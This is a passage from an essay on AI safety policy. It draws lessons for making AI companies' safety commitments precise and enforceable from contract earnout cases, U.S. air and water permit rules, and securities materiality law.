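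The agreement did not define "priority", but only one product fitted the description, an orthopaedic robot called Velys. Lori Will (2024), in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, could therefore compare how the company had treated Velys with how it treated iPlatform, the more ambitious of Auris's two robots:

| | Velys | iPlatform |
|---|---|---|
| Competition inside the company | None | A 25-day contest against Verb, for which Auris diverted more than 80 staff |
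| Combination with another robot | None | Merged with Verb, with more than 200 Verb employees moved onto the team |
| First version | A basic device, to reach the market quickly | A device for complex surgery, against Auris's wishes |
| Staff bonuses | Cash for fast regulatory clearance | New targets that put the first clearance two years after the contract's deadline |

Will concluded that the contest with Verb alone broke the promise, because a priority device would not have had to compete for its survival. But she applied the test in Johnson & Johnson's favour on Monarch, Auris's other robot, finding that the company had not broken the agreement in pursuing that robot's regulatory targets.

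The agreement allowed Johnson & Johnson to "take into account" ten factors, such as safety, competition and expected profit. The company's best argument was that these factors preserved its freedom to make ordinary business decisions, even ones that delayed the targets. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, Abigail LeGrow (2026) rejected this argument. She read the factors as letting the company adjust its efforts within its usual practice for priority devices. If a factor like profit could override that practice, the word "priority" would have had no effect.

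Many AI safety policies similarly make a firm promise and then list considerations that the company may weigh. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets safeguards for each level and also allows for "holistic judgment". The *Fortis* decision suggests that such a list weakens a promise less if the drafter puts a definite standard first and makes the list subordinate to it. Without the word "priority" and a real product to illustrate it, the ten factors might well have justified everything Johnson & Johnson did.

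### The precise term that failed

The Supreme Court reversed the part of Will's decision that concerned the most precise wording in the dispute. The first target was worth $400 million if iPlatform obtained a "510(k) premarket notification" for two kinds of surgery by the end of 2021. This type of notification is a form of clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for devices that closely resemble one already on the market. The FDA later decided that robots like iPlatform had to use another route, called De Novo, for their first clearance.

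Will had found that the change would make little difference to iPlatform, since Johnson & Johnson's own analysts expected a delay of 60 days and Auris had left five months to spare in its schedule. She held that Johnson & Johnson had an implied duty to pursue the new route. LeGrow disagreed because a De Novo approval was not a 510(k) notification, however similar the two might be in practice. The FDA had warned Auris before the merger that the 510(k) route might not be available, so the parties could have added "or any equivalent clearance" to the contract, but they did not.

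Weinstein, Richter and colleagues attribute $300 million of the original award to this target in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. That award totaled more than $1 billion, including interest and damages for a separate fraud. After the appeal, the court entered a final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders.

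The sellers in *Fortis* won on "commercially reasonable efforts" and lost on "510(k)". Anyone could check whether iPlatform had received 510(k) clearance, but the term stopped matching its purpose once the FDA changed its procedure. The parties knew that the FDA might change its mind, yet the contract didn't cover that possibility. AI policies face this problem more often, because tests go out of date faster than medical regulations. A threshold tied to a named benchmark would need wording for what happens when the benchmark becomes too easy or its publisher withdraws it.

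### Which comparison suits an AI company

Comparing a company with its peers works best when it has many peers and their practices are known. Only a few developers build the most capable AI models, and much of their testing is private. If they all cut their testing to keep up with each other, a promise to match "industry practice" would require less.

A company's own practice is easier to examine for anyone with access to its records. Suppose a company promises to test each new model with efforts "consistent with its usual practice for a priority model". An auditor could compare the test with those of earlier priority models by the number of experts used, the weeks they had and the model versions they could reach. But a careless company could keep this promise while remaining careless. Its usual practice could also decline gradually, as each rushed evaluation becomes the standard for the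 next.

Naming one past example, with its date, avoids that decline. A company could promise at least the staff time and access that it gave to testing a particular model in 2025. Velys served as a similar benchmark in *Fortis*, although the agreement described the comparison without naming the product, and the court had to identify it. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological risk, the example will eventually be out of date. A model that works alone for days may need kinds of testing nobody carried out in 2025.

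### "Substantial" performance

Contract law uses a third kind of qualifier to decide what should happen when someone keeps most of a promise. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder built a country house in New York for about $77,000, and the owner refused to pay the last $3,500 or so. The contract required pipe made by the Reading company, but through an oversight the builder had used pipe of the same quality from other manufacturers. Most of it was inside the walls, so replacing it would have meant demolishing large parts of the house.

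Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a 4-3 majority, held that the builder had substantially performed the contract. The owner had to pay, minus the difference in value between the two kinds of pipe, which was close to nothing. Cardozo wrote that the line between important and trivial departures "cannot be settled by a formula". He said a court should consider the purpose of the requirement, the reason for the departure and how harsh it would be to insist on the exact terms. The dissenting judges thought the owner was entitled to the pipe he had ordered, whatever his reasons. Cardozo accepted that parties could make any detail essential if they said so clearly.

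The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, later listed the relevant considerations in section 241 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). To decide whether a failure to perform is material, a court considers:

- how much of the expected benefit the injured party loses;
- how well money can make up for that loss;
- how much the party who failed would forfeit;
- how likely that party is to put the failure right;
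- whether it acted in good faith.

The list has no weights and no passing score, so two judges could apply it to the same facts and disagree. But both sides at least know from it what evidence to bring. The list also separates whether somebody broke a promise from how much the breach matters, two questions that people tend to conflate in disputes about AI companies.

On a strict reading, Anthropic broke its policy when it finished an evaluation three days late. Under the factors in section 241, the failure looks minor, because the public lost almost nothing, Anthropic completed the work and it reported the delay itself. Under the same factors, releasing a model before running a required test would look serious, because most of the test's benefit comes from having the result before release. If the model had helped somebody build a weapon, money would not make up for the loss. A company could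 follow Cardozo's advice by stating which steps it must complete before release and which it can put right later.

### When vague wording is a good choice

Experienced lawyers keep using qualifiers despite how much litigation they cause. One explanation is that precise terms take a long time to negotiate and most deals never end in a dispute. In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), the law professors Albert Choi and George Triantis argue that vague terms can be better even when precise ones would cost little to write. Their main example is the material adverse effect clause.

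Suppose a merger agreement let the buyer withdraw if the target's quarterly profit fell by 30%. The buyer could walk away after a harmless dip, as IBP's might have been. But it would have to complete the purchase if the target had lost its best scientists and the loss had not yet reduced profit. The seller, who still runs the business, could also protect the quarterly figure by cutting research or bringing sales forward. A precise measure captures only part of what the buyer cares about, whereas "material adverse effect" lets a court consider everything that went wrong.

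A vague material adverse effect clause can lead to an expensive trial with an uncertain result. Choi and Triantis argue that this expense can be useful, because it discourages a buyer from invoking the clause on weak grounds. If the damage is serious, the buyer has a better chance of winning and more reason to pay for a trial. This gives the seller a reason to look after the business before the sale closes.

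*IBP* fits this argument only partly. Tyson's founder decided to abandon the merger because of both companies' poor results, and its lawyers looked for legal grounds afterwards, so the cost of a trial did not deter a weak claim. Tyson lost, which may have discouraged later buyers from making similar claims. But Strine had little confidence in his own conclusion, and the cost of a trial deters weak claims less when the judge could easily decide either way.

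The argument also depends on conditions that merger agreements usually meet. An opposing party must have enough at stake to sue and access to the evidence, and a court must be able to impose a decision. *Fortis* met all of these conditions. The former shareholders were owed up to $2.35 billion, and the ten-day trial had 32 witnesses and 6,209 joint exhibits. Some of the most damaging evidence was internal, including an email to Johnson & Johnson's chief executive about why merging the two robots made financial sense "when you consider what will also happen with the contingent payment". Outsiders could not have learned from the company's public statements that it was avoiding a payment it had promised to ignore in its decisions.

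A purely voluntary AI pledge has none of the three. It is addressed to the public, who have usually given nothing in return, so nobody has a contract to enforce. Critics can read a system card but cannot demand the company's emails or question its staff under oath. No judge will decide what "meaningful" means, so the company can rely on the vagueness of its own promise without risking a loss or paying for a trial, the expense that is supposed to discourage weak claims in a merger dispute.

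Anthropic could also change the wording of its policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company, whereas Johnson & Johnson would have needed the sellers' agreement to rewrite "priority medical device" after the merger.

California's SB 53 fills part of this gap, because the state's Attorney General can act against a large developer that breaks its own framework. A vague term in such a framework is therefore less of a problem than the same term in a podcast interview or a private assurance to an investor. But the Attorney General's office has limited staff and many other laws to enforce, while Auris's shareholders had lost a specific sum and had a strong reason to pursue it.

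An AI company could give itself an opposing party by putting its safety commitments into a contract with a large customer, an insurer or a government buyer. That party could negotiate the wording, refuse later changes and demand documents if it suspected a breach. But it would still protect its own interests first, and a customer who wanted the next model quickly might overlook a missed test.

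## "Significant" emissions and enforceable limits in environmental permits

A factory that pollutes the air or water needs a government permit, so it has an opposing party from the start. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies write these permits, and they can inspect a plant, demand its records and take its owner to court. Early pollution laws used terms such as "dense" smoke, which were as vague as those in AI policies. Regulators have since tried several ways to make such terms testable, and some have worked much better than others.

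### Tons per year

In 1977 Congress created a programme to protect areas where the air was cleaner than national standards required. A company in such an area needs a special permit before it builds a major new source of pollution or makes a "major modification" to an existing one, and it must then use the best available pollution controls. A modification is major if it leads to a "significant" increase in emissions. Regulators define "significant" with a list of annual amounts in eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the online text of the federal regulation. In July 2026 the list included these:

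| Pollutant | Significant increase (tons a year) |
|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 100 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 40 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 40 |
| Particulate matter | 25 |
| Sulfuric acid mist | 7 |
| Fluorides | 3 |
| Lead | 0.6 |
| Any regulated pollutant not on the list | Any amount |

Under the last row, a company gains nothing if regulators have not yet set an amount for its pollutant. For a major project within 10 kilometres of a national park or similar area, even an increase below the listed amount is significant if it adds at least 1 microgram per cubic metre to that area's air, averaged over 24 hours.

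A figure like 40 tons can't be applied without rules for calculating the increase, and these rules take up far more of the regulation than the list does. The company first compares a plant's projected emissions after the project with a baseline from its past. If the increase is smaller than the listed amount, the project is not a major modification. Otherwise, the company adds in the plant's other increases and decreases from five years before construction until the new emissions begin. The project is a major modification only if this net increase also reaches the listed amount.

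Suppose a cement plant plans to alter a kiln, which would raise the kiln's sulfur dioxide from 300 to 350 tons a year. (All the figures in this example are invented, and every change meets the regulation's other conditions for being counted.) The increase of 50 tons passes the first step. Three years ago the plant added a heater that emits 25 tons, too little to need the special permit. Last year it closed a dryer that had emitted 30 tons. The net increase is:

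50 (kiln) + 25 (heater) − 30 (dryer) = 45 tons

The project is therefore major. If the company could claim credit for the dryer and ignore the heater, it would report only 20 tons and avoid the permit. The company can claim credit for the dryer only if the closure is "enforceable as a practical matter". If it remained free to restart the dryer, the net increase would be 75 tons. It also can't claim a reduction that EPA already relied on when issuing the plant another permit of this kind, if that permit is still in effect.

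Netting makes it harder to split a large project into small ones, but doesn't prevent it. Three projects of 35 tons each would add 105 tons, yet none would reach the second step, where the earlier ones would count. To stop this, a regulator has to argue that the three projects are really one, which requires the kind of judgement the list was supposed to replace. EPA was still proposing changes to how companies account for a project's emissions in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2024).

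The company can also choose its baseline from any two consecutive years in the past ten, or in the past five for a power station. If the kiln averaged 315 tons during a busy period eight years ago, the increase is only 35 tons and the calculation ends at the first step. But the company must leave out any emissions that were illegal at the time, and it can't choose years with inadequate records. Even if the company forecasts low emissions, the project is major if it actually causes the increases.

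These rules depend on methods for measuring what comes out of a chimney and on plants keeping records for up to a decade. A fixed threshold leaves out most of what determines the harm. For example, 40 tons of sulfur dioxide is significant in an empty desert, but 39 tons upwind of a town is not, unless there is a park nearby.

Amazon's rule for "material" uplift is the nearest equivalent in AI. It uses the same 10% gain for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the threshold for significant emissions of carbon monoxide is 167 times the threshold for lead. An AI policy could likewise vary its thresholds, setting a smaller gain for the weapons that could kill the most people. Netting would also suit models that improve in small steps, because adding up every gain over the past two years would show how much a model had improved in total.

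### Readings by a trained observer

Nineteenth-century bans on "dense" smoke left inspectors and factory owners to argue about whether the smoke they had seen was dense. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann devised a chart they could compare the smoke with. Its grids of black lines on white card look like even shades of grey from a distance. Each shade has a number, and number 2 is 40% black. A city could then ban smoke darker than a given shade.

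EPA's *Method 9* (2016) sets out the modern procedure, which does not use the card. A trained observer estimates by eye the smoke's opacity, meaning the share of the background that it hides. According to a handout from Opaque Smoke School (2024), a private training company, the observer glances at the smoke every 15 seconds for six minutes, which gives 24 readings.

The observer must first pass a test that Opaque Smoke School describes in *How Method 9 Certification Works*. The observer reads the opacity of 25 puffs of black smoke and 25 of white, all of known opacity and in random order, to the nearest 5%. No reading may be wrong by more than 15 percentage points, and the average error for each colour may not exceed 7.5 points. The certificate lasts six months.

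Regulators also know how often qualified observers overestimate opacity, an error that could cause a plant to be wrongly accused. In a handbook on the method, EPA (2020) summarised studies covering 769 sets of 25 readings. For black smoke, observers never overestimated the average opacity by as much as 7.5 percentage points, and in 99% of the sets the overestimate was below 5 points. Observers can also underestimate opacity, but EPA pointed out that this makes a wrongful accusation less likely.

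Method 9 settles how to read the smoke and leaves the limit to other rules. A field manual from EPA (2020) describes three common kinds of state limit, nearly all of which use the Method 9 procedures. Suppose an observer records 20 readings of 15% and 4 readings of 40%, and each state's limit is 20%:

| Kind of limit | Result |
|---|---|
| The average over six minutes may not exceed 20% | Passes, with an average of 19.2% |
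| No single reading may exceed 20% | Fails |
| Smoke may exceed 20% for up to three minutes an hour | Passes so far, with one minute used |

Two inspectors could agree on every emissions reading and still disagree about whether a facility complied if they didn't know which limit applied. Similarly, when AI companies publish test scores without a decision rule, readers can agree on the scores but not on whether they meet the commitment.

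The method needed machines that make smoke of known opacity, schools to run the tests, and observers willing to return twice a year. Its main weakness is that opacity is only a proxy for harm. Carbon monoxide is invisible, so a chimney could pass every reading while emitting a lot of it. But once regulators had defined opacity, instruments could measure it too. The technical standard ASTM *D7520* (2023) describes how to certify a digital camera and software to do this.

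In AI testing, the closest counterpart to the smoke reader is the expert who grades a novice's plan or a model's answer. In Amazon's trial, an adjudicator stepped in only when graders' scores differed by at least twice the largest error a smoke reader may make on a single puff. Companies could require graders to pass a test first, but they would need plans of known quality, and nobody can ethically find out whether a plan for a biological weapon works. A test could instead use harmless laboratory procedures, some of which are known to fail, and check whether graders can pick those out. That would at least identify graders who can't tell a working procedure from a broken one, though grading an attack plan also involves other skills.

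### Hours and production instead of a cap on emissions

In 1983 Louisiana-Pacific, a timber company, began building two factories in Colorado to make waferboard, a panel of pressed wood flakes. Each factory would need the special permit if it had the potential to emit 250 tons or more of any pollutant a year. The company did not get one and relied instead on state permits, which capped each factory at 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds, gases that help form smog. After chimney tests in 1985, EPA decided that both factories were major sources, and the government sued.

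Federal judge Alfred Arraj rejected the company's reliance on the caps for two reasons. First, the company had started building months before the state issued them. Second, the caps did not reduce the factory's "potential to emit", which is the most it could emit given its design and any enforceable restrictions on how it operates. Arraj held that limits on operating hours or on materials burned or produced could reduce this potential, but "blanket restrictions on actual emissions" could not. Adams (1987), in the EPA memo *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation, D. Colo., Interpreting Certain PSD Regulations*, explained that Arraj would have ruled the same way if the caps had existed from the start.

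Although the cap was a precise number for what the law was meant to control, Arraj (1987), in *US v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp*, did not accept it, partly because the definition he was interpreting mentions hours and materials, and partly because limits on those are easier to enforce. An investigator can check hours and output from production records, purchases, internal letters and managers' testimony. A cap on emissions would be "virtually impossible to verify or enforce", since a test at the chimney shows what the factory emitted that day and little about the rest of the year.

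After a trial in March 1988, Arraj found a violation at the company's Kremmling factory but not at its Olathe factory. The penalty was $65,000, which was small for a company of its size (Alushin, 1988, *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation, Civil Action No. 86-A-1880*). In 1993 the government announced an $11.1 million penalty, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, against the same company for failing to follow permitting procedures (Department of Justice, 1993, *EPA Recovers $11.1 Million Penalty and $70 Million in Pollution Controls*).

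EPA turned Arraj's reasoning into instructions for permit writers, which appear in Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*. They start from a simple formula:

potential emissions = emissions per hour at full capacity × share of capacity used × hours of operation

If a permit limits nothing on the right-hand side, the agency assumes that the plant runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. To bring the total down, the permit has to limit the plant's operation or production, and an inspector must be able to enforce the limit in practice. EPA asks for four things:

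- Averaging period. It should be as short as possible and normally no longer than a month. A plant with large, unpredictable swings in production may have a twelve-month limit, provided that it recalculates the total every month.
- Monitoring. If the limit depends on a filter, for example, the permit must specify operating conditions that show whether the filter is working, or require a continuous monitor.
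- Records. The plant must log whatever the permit limits, such as hours or output, and let inspectors see the log.
- Reporting. The permit must state what the plant reports to the agency, along with the test methods it uses.

The averaging period affects how strict and how enforceable a limit is. Suppose a permit allows 4,000 hours of operation in each calendar year. A plant could run for 4,000 hours between July and December and another 4,000 between January and June, for a total of 8,000 hours in twelve months, without breaking its permit. For this reason EPA never accepts a limit based on the calendar year. Hunt and Seitz reject a limit of 8,000 hours a year for a boiler but accept 666 hours a month, which is almost the same total. The monthly limit also lets an inspector act within weeks instead of waiting for the year to end.

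Another example shows how an operating limit can replace a cap. A workshop can use up to 15,000 gallons of coating a month, and each gallon releases 3 pounds of volatile organic compounds. At full capacity it would emit 270 tons a year, over the 250-ton line. If the permit limits the workshop to 13,500 gallons a month, emissions can't exceed 243 tons a year, and an inspector can check this from the purchase records. The objection to caps was largely about what people could measure, since one of the exceptions EPA allows is an hourly emissions limit for a plant whose control equipment is hard to describe in a permit, as long as a continuous monitor measures the emissions.

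A company can also accept an operating limit it doesn't intend to keep. Hunt and Seitz describe a generating unit designed to run around the clock, whose owner applies for a permit limited to 240 hours a year. The owner could start building quickly and ask for more hours later. EPA treats such permits as shams, void from the beginning, and looks for evidence of the company's real plans in loan applications, sales forecasts and reports to investors. An outsider could use the same method on an AI company. Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research is better evidence of what the company expected than a general assurance in a policy.

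Operating limits give companies less freedom. A factory that finds a cleaner process must keep to its permitted hours until the agency changes the permit. The limits also do little good if the company falsifies the evidence. Louisiana-Pacific later admitted that it had tampered with the pollution monitor at Olathe and raised production at night, when inspectors were unlikely to notice. A judge fined it $37 million for this and for misleading claims about its products, as High Country News' *Judge disciplines L-P* reported. Production is harder to hide than emissions because it leaves traces with suppliers and customers, but this only helps if somebody looks for them.

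A promise to keep the risk of catastrophe "low", or even below one in 10,000, is an AI company's version of the blanket cap. People care about that risk, but nobody can measure it. The counterpart of an operating limit would be a promise about the company's own actions, such as giving ten outside experts four weeks with a model before staff may use it widely. People could check logs and invoices to see whether the company did this. The comparison is imperfect because no formula connects weeks of testing to the risk from a model, whereas EPA's formula connects hours to tons, so a plant that keeps to its hours also keeps to its tonnage. An AI company could therefore keep every promise of this kind and still release a dangerous model.

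### From clean water to a limit on each pipe

Water law deals with the same gap between actions and outcomes. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, each state decides what its waters are for, such as fishing or swimming, and what condition they must be in. Some of these standards contain no numbers, such as a requirement that a river be free of toxic substances in harmful amounts. To turn such a standard into a limit for one factory, a permit writer first needs a safe concentration of a chemical in the river, then calculates how much of it the factory can discharge.

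Suppose toxicologists find that fish are safe at 5 micrograms per litre. (These figures are also invented.) The river carries 90 litres a second and already contains 1 microgram per litre, while the factory discharges 10 litres a second. After mixing, 100 litres a second may contain up to 500 micrograms. The river brings 90 of those, which leaves 410 for the factory's 10 litres:

(5 × 100 − 1 × 90) ÷ 10 = 41 micrograms per litre

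In a dry summer the river might carry only 40 litres a second, and the same calculation would give a limit of 21. A cautious permit writer uses the dry-summer limit. The factory can then tell whether it is complying by testing what comes out of its own pipe, without studying the river.

This translation requires toxicology for each chemical, flow records for each river and an agency with staff to do the work. Doing the same for AI would mean converting "significantly help" into a pass mark on a test, using a known relationship between test scores and real-world danger. The field lacks that relationship, as Anterola and colleagues found for biological weapons.

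### San Francisco and the end result

When a permit writer can't do the calculation, they can put the goal itself into the permit instead. EPA did this in its 2019 permit for San Francisco's Oceanside treatment plant. The plant handles sewage and rainwater from the same pipes, and heavy rain can force it to release untreated sewage into the Pacific. Besides ordinary limits, the permit included two terms of this kind. One prohibited any discharge that would "contribute to a violation of any applicable water quality standard". The other prohibited the city from creating "pollution, contamination, or nuisance" as California law defines them.

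In *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Clean Water Act does not allow permit terms like San Francisco's, which made the city responsible for the quality of the ocean without telling it what to do. Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called these terms "end-result" requirements.

Alito began with the text of the Act, which lets EPA impose any "limitation" that is "necessary to meet" water quality standards or "required to implement" them. He argued that a limitation is imposed from outside, whereas a city told only to achieve a result has to devise its own restrictions. He compared EPA to teachers who, when asked to implement a state's math standards, just tell their pupils to pass the test.

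The majority also relied on history. Before 1972, federal officials started with a dirty river and tried to work out who was to blame, which rarely succeeded. Congress replaced that system with direct restrictions on each polluter. Alito thought EPA's terms would bring the old system back and weaken the permit shield, which treats a discharger that follows its permit as complying with the Act. A city could carry out every specific instruction in its permit and still face ruinous penalties because the water was dirty. In a separate case about San Francisco's other plant, the penalties sought came to $10 billion.

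Alito's last structural argument was that many dischargers may share one body of water, and the Act has no method for dividing the blame among them. Oceanside was the only discharger in its part of the ocean, but he reasoned that the Act must mean the same thing there as on a river with many dischargers.

Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the terms were limitations in the ordinary sense. A doctor can tell a patient to lose 20 pounds without prescribing a diet, and an airline can limit the weight of a suitcase without listing what to pack. She disagreed that the terms revived the old system, because they added to specific limits that the city had to obey from the start. She saw no need to ban all such terms, because a city could challenge a term in court as unreasonable if it was too vague or held the city responsible for other people's pollution.

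Barrett's most practical argument was that EPA uses broad terms when it doesn't know enough to write narrow ones. San Francisco, for example, had not updated its long-term plan for sewage overflows since 1991. Alito answered that the agency could demand the information and refuse a permit until it arrived. Barrett replied that refusing a permit might mean shutting down a city's sewers, and that small builders who depend on quick, general permits would face delays.

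Under the ruling, permits can still include limits that are not numbers, such as a requirement to follow "best practices", because that tells a discharger what to do. San Francisco had argued for something close to requiring a number in every limit, and eight of the nine justices rejected that argument. It is less clear how far the ruling extends beyond permits like San Francisco's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed the two terms and sent the permit back to EPA, according to FindLaw's *City and County of San Francisco v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. JD Supra's *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits* describes a state ruling that regulators may drop similar terms without breaking the Act's rule against weakening permits. But CEAC (2025), an association of California's county engineers, reported that the state's water boards believe the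 decision does not apply to permits for large municipal storm drains.

*San Francisco* and *Louisiana-Pacific* both favoured limits on what a plant does over limits on what results, but for different reasons and to the benefit of different sides. The company Louisiana-Pacific wanted a limit on results, which the government said it could not check. The city of San Francisco wanted instructions because it could not tell in advance whether it was complying with a limit on results. Clear instructions can therefore protect both the public and the company, though someone has to know enough to write them.

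An AI company that promises its models will not "contribute to" a catastrophe has made an end-result commitment. Alito's concern about fair warning matters less here, since the company chose the words itself and does not face a $10 billion fine for breaking a voluntary pledge. The problem of shared blame is almost the same. If someone planned an attack with help from three companies' models and a search engine, each company could argue that its contribution was not the one that mattered.

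Barrett's point about information is also stronger for AI than for sewage. EPA has regulated treatment plants for half a century and still lacked the information it needed to write San Francisco's limits. Outsiders know far less about how a new AI model behaves, and the company making the promise knows the most. The company can write its own instructions, but then it decides how demanding they are. A promise about end results is harder to check, but it covers dangers the company failed to anticipate when it wrote its list of tests. A company could promise both specific steps and end results, just as the 2019 permit required both, and let outsiders judge it on the steps first.

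## "Material" facts and "meaningful" warnings in securities disclosure

American securities law uses both open-ended qualifiers and fixed numbers. A company that sells shares to the public may not mislead investors about a "material" fact, and the law sets no numerical threshold for materiality. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, sets percentages and dollar amounts for narrower decisions, such as which lawsuits a company must describe in its annual report.

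### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The usual definition of "material" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a merger. In 1969 National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC, arranged to take over the rest by giving TSC's shareholders its own securities. The two companies sent the shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, one of the shareholders, sued because the statement left out facts that Northway considered material.

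The lower court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. Thurgood Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, thought this set the bar too low because companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". He held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important when voting, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

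Marshall's definition settles whose view counts, which decision the fact must bear on, and what to compare it with, although it contains at least four qualifiers of its own and so hardly removes the vagueness. For example, the companies had not mentioned that National's president was chairman of TSC's board. But they had disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees among the ten directors, so readers already knew that National had influence, and the Court could not call his chairmanship obviously important. Marshall wrote that if the companies had hidden the stake and the nominees, no trial would have been needed to show that the omission was material. By the same logic, leaving one bad test result out of a system card matters more if everything else in the card suggests that the model is harmless.

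The joint statement also contained a disputed qualifier. An investment bank had called the terms fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. National's warrants were trading at $5.25, but the bank valued them at about $3.50 because the deal would add some 2.6 million to the 487,000 in existence. The size of the premium depended on that value and on the date of the other prices:

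| Date of share prices | Value of a warrant | Premium on TSC preferred shares | Premium on TSC common shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7 | $5.25 | 27% | 22% |
| November 7 | $3.50 | 12% | 2% |
| October 9 | $3.50 | 19% | 14% |

The lower court compared the top row with the middle one and concluded that the companies had hidden bad news. The companies preferred the October prices as the baseline, because they thought TSC's shares had since risen on news of the deal. Marshall would not rule that premiums of 19% and 14% were insubstantial, and he left a trial to decide whether shareholders had been misled into expecting more. Replacing "substantial" with "at least 10%" would not have settled the dispute, because the premium on the common shares was above or below 10% depending on the baseline.

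### Probability and magnitude

Many facts that matter to investors concern events that may never happen, such as mergers. The company Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger. It was talking to Combustion Engineering, and in December 1978 it accepted Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold their stock in the meantime sued.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), Basic's lawyers proposed a clear rule that merger talks become material only once the two sides have agreed on the price and structure of the deal. Justice Harry Blackmun accepted that this rule would be easier to follow but wrote that "ease of application alone is not an excuse" for ignoring the purposes of the law. Under the proposed rule, a company could have lied about earlier talks, however much they mattered to investors.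 Blackmun also rejected the appeals court's rule that even trivial talks became material once a company had denied them.

Instead, the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes this as multiplying one by the other. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and faces two uncertain events (the figures are invented):

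- Merger talks have a 10% chance of adding $400 million to its value. The expected gain is $40 million, or 4% of the company.
- A lawsuit has a 90% chance of costing $5 million. The expected loss is $4.5 million, or about 0.5% of the company.

The merger talks matter more, even though they will probably fail. Blackmun did not decide how large the product of probability and magnitude must be, and two honest people could disagree about whether the chance of a merger was 10% or 2%. As evidence of probability, he pointed to things that leave a record, such as board resolutions and actual negotiations. A company has to make these estimates before anyone knows the outcome, and Terrell (2021), in *Materiality In Review*, calls the crystal ball "an essential tool for compliance". A court may review the estimates years later.

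The formula could mislead anyone who borrowed "material" for an AI safety policy, because it counts only what investors stand to gain or lose. Suppose the $1 billion company has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would bankrupt it and kill a million people. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $100,000 a year, or 0.01% of the company. The risk could therefore be immaterial to investors, even though it carries an expected 100 deaths a year and could be intolerable to everybody else.

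### A warning sign too small to be statistically significant

Matrixx Initiatives made Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of its revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court rejects statistical significance requirement in 10b-5 action*. In 2003 and early 2004 the company gave investors optimistic forecasts and publicly dismissed suggestions that Zicam could destroy people's sense of smell. It already knew that doctors and researchers had reported more than ten such cases. When a television programme covered the problem, the share price fell by about a quarter.

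Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 9–0 in 2011, holding that investors can sue over a company's failure to disclose such reports even if their number is not statistically significant (SCOTUSblog, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. *High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument* (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2011) quotes her objection that Matrixx's rule would "artificially exclude" information that investors would otherwise consider significant.

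The decision did not make every complaint material. People who take a popular medicine sometimes fall ill for unrelated reasons, so Sotomayor required more than the existence of reports, such as a credible source or a plausible cause. The reports were also material in light of what Matrixx had told investors about Zicam's safety, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* (2011) explains.

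A small uplift trial can leave an AI company in a similar position. If two of ten novices using a model complete a dangerous step and none of ten without it do, the difference is far from statistically significant. But a reader deciding whether to trust the model would want to know about those two people, especially if the company had announced that the model gave novices no significant help.

### Where the rules use numbers

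Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a figure such as net income is probably immaterial. In 1999 the SEC's staff addressed this practice in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99. The staff accepted 5% as a first step, but wrote that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". After the calculation, a company must ask whether the circumstances make a smaller error important. The staff's examples include an error that:

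- hides a change in earnings or another trend;
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations;
- turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse;
- keeps the company within the terms of a loan;
- increases managers' pay;
- conceals an illegal transaction.

Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it earns 99 cents, but an error raises the reported figure to $1.00. The error is only about 1%, but it hides that the company missed expectations, so it may be material despite the 5% presumption. The staff also warned companies against making small errors deliberately, since a manager who shifts earnings by 1% on purpose probably thinks investors will care. A company also has to consider its errors both separately and together.

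Courts do not have to follow the bulletin, which is SEC staff guidance, but some have found it persuasive. In *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), a federal appeals court relied on it when refusing to dismiss a case about an alleged misstatement worth 1.7% of revenue. The drawback is that a company can never be completely certain that a misstatement below 5% is immaterial. A list of exceptions still narrows the later argument, because each side knows which facts to look for.

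An AI developer could use the same structure for Amazon's 10-point rule. A gain of less than ten points would count as immaterial unless, for example, the success rate without the model was almost zero, or small gains at several stages multiplied into a large one. The company would have to publish the exceptions before the trial, because otherwise it could decide afterwards which ones applied.

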